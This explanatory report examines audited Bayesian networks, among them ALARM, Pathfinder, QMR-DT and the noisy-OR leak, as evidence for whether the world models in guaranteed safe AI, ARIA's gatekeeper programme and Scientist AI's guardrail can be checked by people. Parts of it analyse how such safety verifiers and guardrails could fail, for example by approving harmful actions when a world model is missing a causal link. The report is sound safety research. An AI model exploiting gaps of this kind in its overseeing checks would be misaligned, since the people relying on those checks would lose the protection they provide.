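# Large audited probabilistic models as evidence about world models for AI safety

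## Explicit probabilistic models and what it means to audit one

An explicit probabilistic model describes part of the world through variables, links and probabilities that people can read, unlike the weights of a neural network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines guaranteed safe AI, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI. Both are proposals for making advanced AI safe that rely on a world model people can inspect. Engineers, physicians and economists have built large explicit models since the 1970s, and outsiders have reviewed some of them. That record is evidence on whether one model can cover enough of the world and still be checkable by people.

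### A network with three variables

Many of these models are Bayesian networks, also called belief networks. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and they are usually its direct causes. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

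A model of a kitchen smoke detector, for example, has three yes/no variables: Fire, Toast (somebody has burnt the toast) and Detector (the alarm sounds). Arrows run from Fire and Toast to Detector. The builder has to supply six numbers, which are invented here for illustration.

| Variable | Situation | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | any | 0.01 |
| Toast | any | 0.10 |
| Detector | fire and burnt toast | 0.99 |
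| Detector | fire only | 0.95 |
| Detector | burnt toast only | 0.40 |
| Detector | neither | 0.01 |

The whole network represents the product of its tables. *bnRep* (Leonelli, 2024), a paper on a public collection of 214 published networks, gives the general rule that P(Y₁, …, Yₚ) is the product of P(Yᵢ | parents of Yᵢ) over all the variables. Here, P(Fire, Toast, Detector) = P(Fire) × P(Toast) × P(Detector | Fire, Toast).

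Suppose the detector sounds. How likely is a fire? The detector can sound in four situations:

- fire and burnt toast: 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.00099
- fire only: 0.01 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.00855
- burnt toast only: 0.99 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.03960
- neither: 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.00891

These add up to 0.05805, of which the two situations with a fire contribute 0.00954, so the probability of fire is 0.00954 / 0.05805, or about 16%. If somebody then sees burnt toast, only the first and third lines remain possible, and the probability of fire falls to 0.00099 / 0.04059, or about 2.4%. Both probabilities are calculated from the six numbers and the two arrows rather than entered by the builder. This lets a small model answer many questions, but it also means a reader can't judge the answers just by looking down the table.

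### Why size is hard to state as one number

Detector has two parents, so it needs four numbers. A yes/no variable with k yes/no parents needs one number for each combination of their values, or 2ᵏ in total. That is 1,024 numbers for ten parents and 1,048,576 for twenty. Variables with more than two values need even more. A variable with ten values and three parents of ten values each needs 9 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 9,000 numbers. The first factor is nine because the probabilities in each row must sum to one, so the tenth follows from the other nine. Builders often avoid the full table with a shortcut such as noisy-OR, which needs only one number for each parent.

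So the number of variables is a poor guide to how much there is to read. bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository*, a page of benchmark networks that accompanies a statistics package, lists how many variables, arrows and parameters each network has. Parameters are the numbers a model needs before it can compute anything. The last column below is a simple division.

| Network | Variables | Arrows | Parameters | Parameters per variable |
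|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALARM | 37 | 46 | 509 | 14 |
| MILDEW | 35 | 46 | 540,150 | 15,433 |
| PATHFINDER | 109 | 195 | 72,079 | 661 |
| ANDES | 223 | 338 | 1,157 | 5 |
| MUNIN | 1,041 | 1,397 | 80,592 | 77 |

ALARM and MILDEW have the same number of arrows and almost the same number of variables, yet MILDEW has about a thousand times as many parameters. The difference must come from how many values its variables take and how many arrows point to the same variable. MILDEW has the fewest variables of the five models but the most parameters. Marcot (2012), in *Metrics for evaluating performance and uncertainty of Bayesian network models*, treats the numbers of variables, links, values per variable and conditional probabilities as separate measures of complexity, distinct from how well a model predicts.

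Parameter counts can also exaggerate the work that went into a model. A builder may fill a table of thousands of entries from one formula, or copy one piece of network many times. In *Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks*, Mahoney and Laskey (1996) describe building military intelligence networks with one template for equipment attrition, which they reused for each equipment type. They also noticed that when two rows of a table hold the same probabilities, a standard network has no place to record whether the builder meant them to be equal, so a reader can't tell from the network whether the match is a coincidence.

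### Models written as programs

A probabilistic program is a more flexible way to write such a model. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) describes it as ordinary code with two added operations, drawing a value at random and conditioning on an observation. The code describes how causes produce data, and an inference algorithm works back from the data to the causes. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) gives a four-line example that tosses two fair coins, observes that at least one came up heads, and returns both results. The observation rules out two tails and leaves three equally likely outcomes, so the probability of two heads rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

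The detector network would fit in a few lines of such code. Unlike a fixed graph, a short program with a loop of random length can describe a model with no upper limit on its number of variables. Such a model has no finite table to count, so lines of code become the natural measure of size. This measure is very rough, because a reader has to think through every path the code might take.

### What an audit examines

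Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide, and one grade requires causal models "fully audited by human domain experts". That phrase could cover very different amounts of work. Here, an audit means that people other than a model's builders review it against stated criteria. They can examine four things.

**Structure.** An audit should also check whether the model has the right variables and arrows. The detector network has no arrow between Toast and Fire, so it treats them as independent, but burning toast does start some kitchen fires. Suppose fires break out on 5% of the occasions when toast burns, while the overall rate stays at 1%. All six numbers in the network are still correct, so a reviewer who checked only the numbers would pass the model. But the probability of fire given a sounding detector and burnt toast is now 11.5%, not the 2.4% calculated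 from the network.

**Numbers.** Raising the probability that the detector sounds for no reason from 1% to 5% lowers the probability of fire after it sounds from 16% to 10%. Such numbers often come from a phrase rather than a measurement. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026), which describes a triage network for rescue robots, had to turn the statement that a leg amputation "almost always" causes severe bleeding into a probability. An auditor can reasonably ask whether that means 0.9 or 0.99, because exceptions are ten times as common at 0.9.

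**Calculation.** An audit can check whether the software computes what the model implies, since it may not. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) shows that the dominant way of handling observations in probabilistic languages can give ill-defined programs and answers that disagree with statistical theory. In *Recommendations Concerning Energy Information Model Documentation, Public Access, and Evaluation*, Wood and Mason (1979) describe how a US software archive ran three government energy models on its own machines. The results did not entirely match those of the agency that had supplied the models, and at the time of writing nobody had explained why. These were economic models, but the same check applies to Bayesian networks.

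**Supporting evidence.** An audit needs to establish where each arrow and number came from, and medical papers often don't say. *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues, 2020) found that when a network's structure came from expert knowledge, the paper rarely described how it was drawn, and that many papers gave no detail on how experts supplied the probabilities. An outsider can read such a network and form an opinion of it, but can't trace its numbers to a source. Some papers don't disclose the parameters at all, so nobody can reproduce their results.

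Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, similarly distinguishes a model's assumptions, its data and its computer code, and adds a separate check of whether the model's outputs are accurate enough for its purpose. This check, called output testing, is easy to confuse with an audit. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) is a recent example of output testing. A language model supplied the probability tables for a network about people's intention to seek Ayurvedic care, and the researchers tested eleven predictions about which way the output should move when an input changed, of which seven held. The paper argues that such a result would be impossible if the tables were random or systematically biased, but the claim about bias seems too strong. In the detector network, a sounding detector raises the probability of fire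 whether the false-alarm rate is 1% or 5%, so both tables pass a test of direction even though one of them must be wrong.

Output tests catch problems that readers miss, especially reasonable parts that behave unreasonably together. But there can be too many cases to test them all. Twenty yes/no observations, each of which may also be missing, give 3²⁰ possible cases, about 3.5 billion. A test also needs something to compare the output with. Sargent notes that when nobody can experiment on a system, or the system does not exist yet, theories about it remain proposals. This applies to a model of catastrophes that have never happened, so most of the assurance has to come from examining the model's internals.

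Who checks the model also matters. In the triage project, three emergency specialists supplied the knowledge and then reviewed the draft. That is a sensible way to build a network, but it isn't an audit, because the specialists were checking a model of their own opinions.

### Reading everything, sampling and spot checks

Reviews by outsiders differ in depth too. Wood and Mason list four levels: a review of the published literature, an overview of the documentation and code, an "independent audit", and an in-depth assessment. The independent audit is narrower than its name suggests, because the assessors design experiments and watch the modellers run them. Outsiders operate the model themselves and change its structure only in the in-depth assessment. For a model that is already complete, Sargent usually advises evaluating only the checks that the builders made, because a full independent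 effort at that stage costs so much for what it yields. Somebody could truthfully describe a model as independently reviewed after any of these reviews.

A reviewer has to decide how many items to check. For financial audits, *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, allows an auditor to test all items, select specific ones, or draw a sample. The choice limits what the auditor may conclude. An auditor who spot-checks items that look large, risky or odd may not project the results to the rest. Results from a representative sample can be projected, with some risk of error.

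Suppose a reviewer checks 300 of PATHFINDER's 72,079 parameters at random and finds no mistakes. If 1% of all the parameters were wrong, a sample would be this clean only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The reviewer can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, but that still allows about 700 wrong numbers, and the reviewer can't tell from the sample where they are or whether any of them matter. A spot check can better target errors that matter if reviewers choose parameters by their influence on the model's conclusions. Mahoney and Laskey ranked their networks' inputs by how much each one changed the conclusion and had experts review the rankings, which exposed inconsistencies that the team then corrected. The method varied one input at a time, so it could miss inputs that matter only in combination.

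Full reading also has limits. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the companion standard on sampling, warns that an auditor may examine every item and still miss a material error, either because the procedure was wrong for the purpose or because the auditor failed to recognise the error. It also says that sampling recorded items can't reveal omitted ones, so an auditor looking for unrecorded sales starts from the shipping documents. The same is true of world models. A reviewer would need something from outside the detector network, such as a log of past false alarms, to find out that it has no variable for steam from a kettle. Mahoney and Laskey also write that a network with hundreds or thousands of variables is "far too complex to comprehend as an entity", so even people who read all of it do so in pieces.

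### Scope, and how to compare models

Scope is the range of events, causes and effects that a model represents. No model includes everything, but its scope is adequate if it covers everything relevant to the decision at hand. The detector network may be adequate for deciding whether to get out of bed when the detector sounds, but not for deciding whether to buy that detector, because it has no variable for a flat battery. Sargent says more generally that if a model has to answer several questions, somebody has to establish its validity for each of them. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that a world model need not be complete, but they want it to cover all potential future effects of the AI system that bear on the safety specification, their term for the mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The list of those effects could be short for a narrow controller and very long for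 a system that gives advice to the public.

Models from different fields can be compared on five measures. The first is size, counting variables, arrows and parameters together. The second is breadth of domain, which size doesn't capture. MILDEW, for example, has more parameters than MUNIN but covers a single plant disease. The third is the labour of building the model. *Building large-scale Bayesian networks* (Neil, Fenton and Nielson, 2000) traces this labour to two obstacles, getting the graph right and getting the probabilities out of people. The fourth is depth of audit, which covers who reviewed the model, which of the four things they examined and how much of each. Depth also takes time; for example, the project behind the MIT Model Assessment Group's *Independent assessment of energy policy models* spent a year on two models. The fifth is what people found afterwards, in later reviews,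 in use or in accidents. This matters because a clean audit report can mean a sound model or a weak audit, and it usually takes later evidence to tell which.

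## What guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI ask of a world model

The track record of large audited models matters to AI safety only to the extent that guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI need such models. In guaranteed safe AI, the world model is a premise of a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues combine a safety specification, a world model that predicts the effects of each of the AI system's outputs, and a verifier that establishes, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification. The verifier may produce a formal proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that converges as computing power grows.

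Without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between an AI system's inputs and outputs. It might prove that a medical assistant never recommends more than a fixed dose, but not that patients who follow the advice come to no harm, because the harm happens outside the computer. With a world model, the proof can also cover outcomes. The AI system can stay a black box, and the framework sets no conditions on how developers train the system. That is a large part of the framework's appeal, but it means people have to trust the world model and the specification instead.

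In the smoke detector network, suppose a household robot may silence the alarm only if the probability of fire is below 5%, and the robot sees burnt toast. Without an arrow from Toast to Fire, the network gives a probability of 2.4%, so the verifier approves. With the arrow, the probability is 11.5%, so the verifier should refuse. Both proofs are valid, so checking them would not reveal that the first starts from a false premise.

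Besides covering every relevant future effect, the world model should therefore over-approximate these effects where feasible, by allowing every behaviour the real system might show and usually more. A cautious builder of the detector network could enter a false-alarm rate of "1% to 5%" instead of a single number. The probability of fire after an alarm would then lie between 10% and 16%, and a guarantee that holds over that whole range doesn't depend on the exact rate. But the range doesn't correct for the missing arrow, because over-approximation only protects against errors in what somebody thought to treat as uncertain.

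How much the world model has to cover depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice. This would take a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful can depend on so many facts. They also consider forbidding only advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful. The world model would then have to cover much less, but this approach would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black box. Scientist AI is partly an attempt to build a system whose stated beliefs people could rely on.

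### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if somebody built them successfully:

- **Level 0:** There is no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design of the AI system.
- **Level 1:** The world model is a trained black-box simulator.
- **Level 2:** A machine-learned generator produces probabilistic causal models. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to specific human-made models.
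- **Level 3:** Human domain experts have fully audited one or more probabilistic causal models, which machine learning may have helped to produce.
- **Level 4:** Somebody has formally verified that the models are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- **Level 5:** There is no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

A Level 2 generator produces many candidate models and assigns each a probability. A reviewer might test it by looking up the probability of a well-supported published model of how measles spreads. The generator fails if it assigns that model almost no probability while favouring models that contradict it. This form of output testing takes much less work than an audit because nobody has to read all the candidates, though it is also less informative. It can show that the generator has learned what people already know, but it gives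 little assurance about parts of the world that nobody has modelled, which may well include the effects of a new kind of AI system.

"Enough credence" is also hard to define. If a thousand variants of the measles model fit the data about equally well, even an excellent generator would assign each one only about 0.1% credence. A reviewer would have to group the variants that make the same predictions, and deciding which ones belong together already takes expert judgement.

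Level 3 requires the most work from human reviewers, though its definition doesn't specify how thorough a full audit must be. The definition also allows a probability distribution over models instead of a single model. Experts might then have more models than they could read, and would have to audit only the most probable ones or the parts that many models share.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that when a language model writes a world model as a probabilistic program, the result can count as Level 2 or Level 3. The level depends on how far people have audited the model, even if the technology is identical.

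Level 4 would replace much of this work with proof, but would take an immense amount of computation. Even then, according to a footnote added in a later version of the paper, whether a molecule is toxic to humans would depend on facts about human cells, which nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. People or machines would still have to infer such facts from observations, and an auditor would still have reason to check them. One system can also mix levels, for example by using a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of its dealings with people.

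Dalrymple and colleagues think that building a model by hand probably gives the best understanding of its assumptions and of where it applies. Engineers have built such models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists have built them for epidemics and particle physics. But Dalrymple and colleagues concede that hand-built models may not be accurate enough for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. They write that machines must learn or generate the model in those cases.

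The concession is about writing models. Level 3 still requires human experts to audit the result in full, which assumes that people can check a model they could not have written. That is plausible in mathematics, where following a proof is usually much easier than finding it. It is less obvious for a model of an economy, where a reviewer has to compare each arrow and number with evidence from outside the model. The history of large hand-built models is most relevant to this assumption.

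The later version, a self-described position paper, keeps the six levels and the concession. Besides the footnote on physics, it adds that a world model should handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, for which nobody can justify a probability. The false-alarm range of 1% to 5% is a simple way to express Knightian uncertainty. Using a range changes the reviewer's task slightly, from judging whether a number is right to judging whether the range is wide enough.

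### What ARIA asked for, and how its plans changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK research funder, supports this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), by the programme's first director, describes a plan for a "gatekeeper", an AI that understands the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits. Frontier AI would help build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, search for proofs about the model, and train a controller that is easy to verify.

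The mathematical models would be the "root of trust", meaning that every later proof takes them as given. For that reason, Dalrymple writes, they "must be audited by teams of humans". The models must therefore be written in a language that people can understand and software can reason about. AI "copilots" could help write the models while domain experts supervise.

The models were meant to cover much less than the world economy. They would cover the causal pathways by which an AI system with a specific task may cause harm, and the programme aimed to demonstrate them in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. But Dalrymple wanted models from different fields to connect, because a lockdown changes the demand for electricity and vaccine research changes the course of an epidemic. So an auditor of the grid model might need to know something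 about epidemics.

The plan had three technical areas: tools, machine learning and applications. One aim of the machine learning area was to show that frontier AI can help experts build excellent models of complex real-world systems. In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team for the main phase of that work. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier AI had improved faster than expected, so many of the capabilities the team would have developed were likely to arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen no applicant. ARIA decided to broaden the work on tools instead, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration became a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

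In May 2026, Ammann, by then the programme's director, set out a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. She confirms that ARIA cancelled the machine learning area and moved its £18 million to tools. She also gives a political reason for the change of course: timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

The applications start with cybersecurity, where formal verification has worked before. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The world model in such a project mostly describes software and hardware that people designed, and it needs to cover little of how users or markets will react. Success with a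 firewall would therefore be valuable but would provide little evidence about whether people can audit a model of an economy.

Ammann keeps scientific modelling as a further aim, in fields such as climate, epidemiology, ecology and macroeconomics. She says the purpose there is to make complex models more formal, auditable and useful for decisions, not to certify autonomy. She expects that such fields may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". Consistency is a much weaker target. The detector network without the arrow from Toast to Fire is consistent, but it would still let the robot silence the alarm during a fire.

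In the new thesis, AI agents would produce formal models and proofs in large quantities. People would still be auditors, but only of the specifications and the assumptions on which the proofs rest. A proof checker can verify the steps in between, but it can't establish whether an assumption about the environment is true, so people would still have to do the hardest part of a world-model audit.

Neither ARIA document mentions a failed attempt to audit a large world model, so the change of course is only weak evidence against the idea. It mainly reduces what we can expect to learn, because the cancelled area would have produced models of complex systems for people to examine, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

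### Scientist AI as proposed in 2025

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* starts from the view that the main danger is AI systems that pursue goals. Scientist AI would explain and predict without pursuing goals. One use would be as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

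The design has a world model and a separate inference machine. The world model generates theories that could explain the available observations. Each theory consists of statements in ordinary or formal language, linked as causes and effects. The inference machine uses the theories to give the probability of any answer to any question.

The world model considers many theories and weights each one by Bayes' rule. The weight of a theory T given data D is proportional to P(D | T) × P(T). The first factor measures how well the theory fits the data. The second favours short theories because it falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. If each extra bit halves the second factor, a theory that is ten bits longer than another that fits the data equally well gets 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024 of its weight.

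The probability of an answer Y to a question X is then the weighted average over the theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T), summed over all theories T.

For example, suppose two theories have a weight of 0.5 each. According to the first, a proposed action is harmless, and according to the second, it has a 20% chance of causing serious harm. The average risk is 10%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would block the action. A system that had settled on the first theory would have reported no risk. Protecting against this kind of overconfidence is the main reason for keeping many theories.

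A person could read either theory, but the answer of 10% is harder to check in a realistic case, because there are far too many theories to list and add up. The design therefore uses a neural network as the inference machine and trains it largely on examples simulated from the world model. A reader can't follow, step by step, how the network's weights turn the theories into a probability. The proposed remedy is for the system to explain its answers in summary and justify each step in more depth on request.

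The weights of the theories raise a similar problem. For a large theory, P(D | T) is too hard to compute exactly, and the paper suggests that the inference machine may estimate it. An auditor could then agree with every statement in the harmful theory but be unable to check why its weight is 0.5. If the weight were 0.05, the probability of harm would be 1% and the guardrail would allow the action.

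The 2025 design is meant to produce readable theories, but it doesn't require a full expert audit before use. Dalrymple and colleagues place this general approach, learning a distribution over theories from data, at Level 2, or at Level 4 if the model passes additional checks. The 2025 design has a wider scope than anything in ARIA's first thesis, because a user may ask about any subject. Training can also miss good theories. As a partial safeguard, the paper proposes giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, which helps with known hazards but not with those no scientist has described. At the time, researchers had tried the theory-generating methods only on short theories in particular domains.

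### The 2026 revision

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more mathematical version. It centres on a Predictor, which estimates how likely one statement is to be true given others. The Predictor's target is the probability that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would reach from a broad prior and a fixed dataset.

Causal models still appear in the mathematics. Each assigns to every statement a set of direct causes and a rule that determines whether the statement is true. There are so many statements that a causal model "cannot be an explicit list of such equations", so Bengio and colleagues treat it as a program that returns the rule for any given statement. The ideal reasoner treats these programs as hypotheses and averages over them. Training pushes the Predictor towards that average without anyone having to write out or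 read a causal model. This version therefore no longer needs an explicit world model that people audit. Its safety case depends on the data, the training and an argument that dangerous Predictors are rare.

Every record in the data must be marked either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or as something that somebody said. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the record contains only the fact that the website made the claim. The statement that the Earth is flat is separate and hidden, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability. The aim is a system that can answer whether something is true without imitating what people would say. The paper sets requirements for the marking but doesn't supply an algorithm for it.

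No part of training may favour a Predictor because of the effects its answers have in the world, though the Predictor can learn to forecast those effects. At deployment, a guardrail compares the predicted risk of a designated harm if the system releases an answer with the risk if it stays silent. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise that risk too much.

**Rarity.** The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

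P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The authors sort randomly initialised Predictors into bands with about the same training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The proof takes only a few lines, and the strength of the guarantee depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small. The authors acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

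The paper illustrates why R might be tiny with a mental-health chatbot that does severe harm to 100 users, each through 100 messages that the guardrail wrongly approves. If 1% of Predictors make any single one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper calls the 1% illustrative and notes that the theorem does not assume independence, but the share in the example is this small almost entirely because the errors are assumed to be independent. If one shared misjudgement, such as failing to recognise growing emotional dependence as harmful, produced all the errors and 1% of Predictors had it, the share would be 1%. The paper's appendix accepts that this rarity can disappear in a related case, when harmful errors lie in directions that training error barely penalises. A reviewer could look for such a misjudgement among the variables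 and arrows of an explicit model, but the Predictor has no such list to check.

The theorem also measures danger by the ideal reasoner's judgement, which may differ from the truth. If the dataset holds too little information about a hazard, the ideal reasoner may underestimate it, and so will a perfectly trained Predictor. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether the data are good enough to prevent this. They also have to assume that the guardrail would be safe enough over a whole deployment if the ideal reasoner operated it. Scientist AI therefore still needs adequate scope, but in its data rather than its model. Somebody must establish that the system can infer the relevant hazards from its records, which is arguably harder to do by inspection than establishing that a model represents them, as guaranteed safe AI requires.

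People can still check two parts of the system. The software around the Predictor must choose and release answers by explicit, audited criteria. A component called the Explainer also proposes statements that bear on a question, and people can inspect them together with the probabilities that the Predictor gives them. This trace records the reasoning behind one answer, so reading it takes much less work than auditing a world model but gives less assurance about other answers. The authors also concede that the network might hold beliefs that are never expressed in words. Testers can search for dangerous Predictors directly, and finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove the claim.

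### The requirements side by side

The record of explicit models is most relevant to Level 3 and to ARIA's 2024 thesis, because both depend on a full human audit. It is relevant to the 2026 Scientist AI mainly as evidence about scope.

| Version | Scope | Form | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI, Level 2 | All future effects relevant to the safety specification | Learned generator of causal models | Tests against specific human-made models |
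| Guaranteed safe AI, Level 3 | The same | One or more causal models, possibly machine-made | Full audit by domain experts |
| ARIA thesis, 2024 | Ways in which an AI system with a specific task may cause harm | Mathematical models in a language that people understand | Audit by teams of humans |
| ARIA thesis, 2026 | Cybersecurity first, with physical and scientific systems as later aims | Formal models, specifications and proofs, with AI agents doing much of the work | Audit of specifications and assumptions |
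| Scientist AI, 2025 | Any question a user may ask | Weighted causal theories in readable statements, and a neural network that answers questions | Inspection of theories and explanations, with no full audit required |
| Scientist AI, 2026 | Any valid statement in language, mathematics or code, with enough data to infer the relevant hazards | Neural network, with causal models only implicit | Audit of the criteria for releasing answers, and optional inspection of explanations |

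## The largest hand-built medical networks

Level 3 of guaranteed safe AI requires a model that covers everything relevant and that experts have read in full. Physicians and computer scientists made an early attempt at such coverage when they built diagnostic networks. These networks grew from a few dozen variables in the late 1980s to more than 11,000 in 1994. Mahoney and Laskey recall that Pathfinder, with 109 variables, counted as large in the early 1990s, and that CPCS-BN, with 448, was one of the largest in use by 1994.

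| Network | Domain | Variables | Links and parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARM | Patient monitoring | 37 | 46 links, 509 parameters |
| Pathfinder | Diseases of the lymph nodes | 109 | 195 links, 72,079 parameters |
| CPCS-BN | Medical diagnosis | 448 | A formula in place of full tables |
| MUNIN | Nerve disorders | 1,041 | 1,397 links, 80,592 parameters |
| QMR-DT | Internal medicine | 4,574 | 40,740 links, about 45,300 parameters |
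| Iliad, as a network | Internal medicine, gynaecology, dermatology, psychiatry | 11,406 | Up to 62 causes for one finding |

The figures for ALARM, Pathfinder and MUNIN come from the benchmark repository. *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1991) describes QMR-DT and mentions MUNIN for comparison. Like the repository, it gives MUNIN over 1,000 variables, but it puts the number of links at about 2,500, perhaps because it refers to a different version.

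Pathfinder has more parameters than QMR-DT but about a fortieth of the variables. Its builders could reasonably assume one disease at a time, because lymph-node diseases that coincide usually sit in different nodes or in different parts of one node. The expert could also compare a few similar diseases, considering only the findings that distinguish them, and these overlapping pieces together defined the whole network. General medicine is harder to divide up because patients often have several diseases at once, so QMR-DT has to allow for any combination of its 534 diseases.

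### Noisy-OR and the leak

QMR-DT's builders used noisy-OR, which replaces each full probability table with a short formula. A network like QMR-DT would have been impossible to write down with full tables.

Take one finding, meaning anything a physician can note about a patient, such as a symptom or a test result. Each disease i that the patient has may cause the finding through its own mechanism, with probability qᵢ. Causes that the model doesn't list may also produce it, such as a missing disease or a false-positive test, and their combined probability is called the leak. The finding is absent only if all these mechanisms fail. If they fail independently, their probabilities of failure multiply:

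P(finding absent | diseases present) = (1 − leak) × Π(1 − qᵢ), over the diseases present.

In the smoke detector network, the leak is 0.01, the probability that the detector sounds with neither fire nor burnt toast. For the detector to sound in 95% of cases with fire alone and 40% with burnt toast alone, q must be about 0.949 for fire and 0.394 for toast. With both present, the detector stays silent with probability 0.99 × 0.051 × 0.606, or about 3%, so it sounds 97% of the time, compared with 99% in the full table. Noisy-OR requires one fewer number than the full table, but the builder can't choose the probability for fire and toast together independently of the others.

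The saving grows quickly with the number of causes. For a finding with ten possible causes, a full table needs 1,024 numbers, while noisy-OR needs 11 (ten values of q and a leak). QMR-DT has 40,740 links to 4,040 findings, an average of about ten causes per finding, so full tables would have needed more than four million numbers. In the Iliad network, where one finding can have 62 causes, a single table could need 2⁶² entries, over four billion billion, while noisy-OR needs 63 numbers.

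Besides saving work, the leak gives a nonzero probability to findings that none of the patient's supposed diseases can cause. Without it, a single false-positive test could rule out the correct diagnosis.

Noisy-OR's assumptions often fail in medicine. The formula assumes that each disease causes the finding through a separate mechanism, but Shwe and colleagues give a counterexample from their own network. Plasma-cell myeloma and primary hyperparathyroidism both weaken muscles by raising blood calcium, so their effects aren't independent. Noisy-OR also can't represent one disease preventing what another causes. Each factor (1 − qᵢ) is at most one, so adding a disease can never make a finding less likely, even if the disease lowers blood pressure and the finding is high blood pressure.

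Noisy-OR also needs yes/no variables. For CPCS-BN, Pradhan, Provan and colleagues (*Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks*, 1994) used a generalisation called noisy-MAX, which allows variables with more than two values, such as a disease that can be absent, mild or severe. They also wrote software that shows one part of the network at a time and recalculates the leaks to stand in for the parts out of view. This helps reviewers, who could otherwise mistake a cause that is out of view for one the builders forgot.

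### From expert scores to probabilities

QMR-DT's content came from INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program that the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople began at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalls that Pople's first version included a good deal of anatomy and physiology, but ran slowly and often got stuck in loops. They replaced it in 1972 with a much simpler design, in which each disease has a profile listing its findings. This design let them cover more diseases, partly because it left out most of the information about why findings go with a disease.

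Experts scored the entries by hand. The frequency score, from 1 (rarely) to 5 (essentially always), recorded how often patients with the disease have the finding. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, recorded how strongly the finding points to that disease rather than others. Each finding also had an import score, from 1 to 5, for how much it needs to be explained. The program converted the scores into points and settled on a diagnosis once that diagnosis led its nearest competitor by enough points.

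Quick Medical Reference (QMR) succeeded INTERNIST-1 in the 1980s. Its knowledge base took over 20 person-years to build and by 1989 covered more than 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. Assuming 2,000 working hours a year, that is about an hour for each of its roughly 40,000 links. QMR-DT, the probabilistic version, has only 534 diseases because it used the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base from about 1986.

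To convert QMR's frequency scores to probabilities, the QMR-DT team asked Randolph Miller, one of QMR's main developers, for a range for each score. They used the midpoints as the values of q: 2.5% for the lowest score, then 20%, 50% and 80%, and 98.5% for the highest.

Each of the 40,740 link probabilities therefore takes one of five values. An auditor can read them quickly but can't learn much from a precise figure like 98.5%, because the score behind it is as vague as the "almost always" in the triage network for rescue robots.

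The conversion also changed what a frequency means. The experts had scored how often patients with a disease have a finding, whatever the cause. In noisy-OR, q is the probability that the disease itself produces the finding, and a separate leak probability covers causes the network leaves out. In QMR-DT, the leak for a rapid heartbeat is 0.153. If a disease has a frequency score of 2 for this finding, which stands for 20%, the network gives a patient with only that disease a 32% probability of a rapid heartbeat (1 − 0.847 × 0.80). A reviewer who compared the 20% with a published frequency could approve it without noticing that the network predicts 32%.

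The leaks had a weaker basis. One member of the team estimated, for each of 44 findings, the probability p that a significant disease is responsible when the finding occurs. A straight line fitted to these estimates gave values of p from 0.39 for an import score of 1 to 0.92 for a score of 5, and the team used those values for all 4,040 findings. Import explained only 41% of the variation in the 44 estimates. A finding's leak is the probability that a listed disease causes it, multiplied by (1 − p)/p. If listed diseases cause a finding in 2% of patients and its import is 3, then p is 0.65 and the leak is 0.02 × 0.35/0.65, or about 1.1%.

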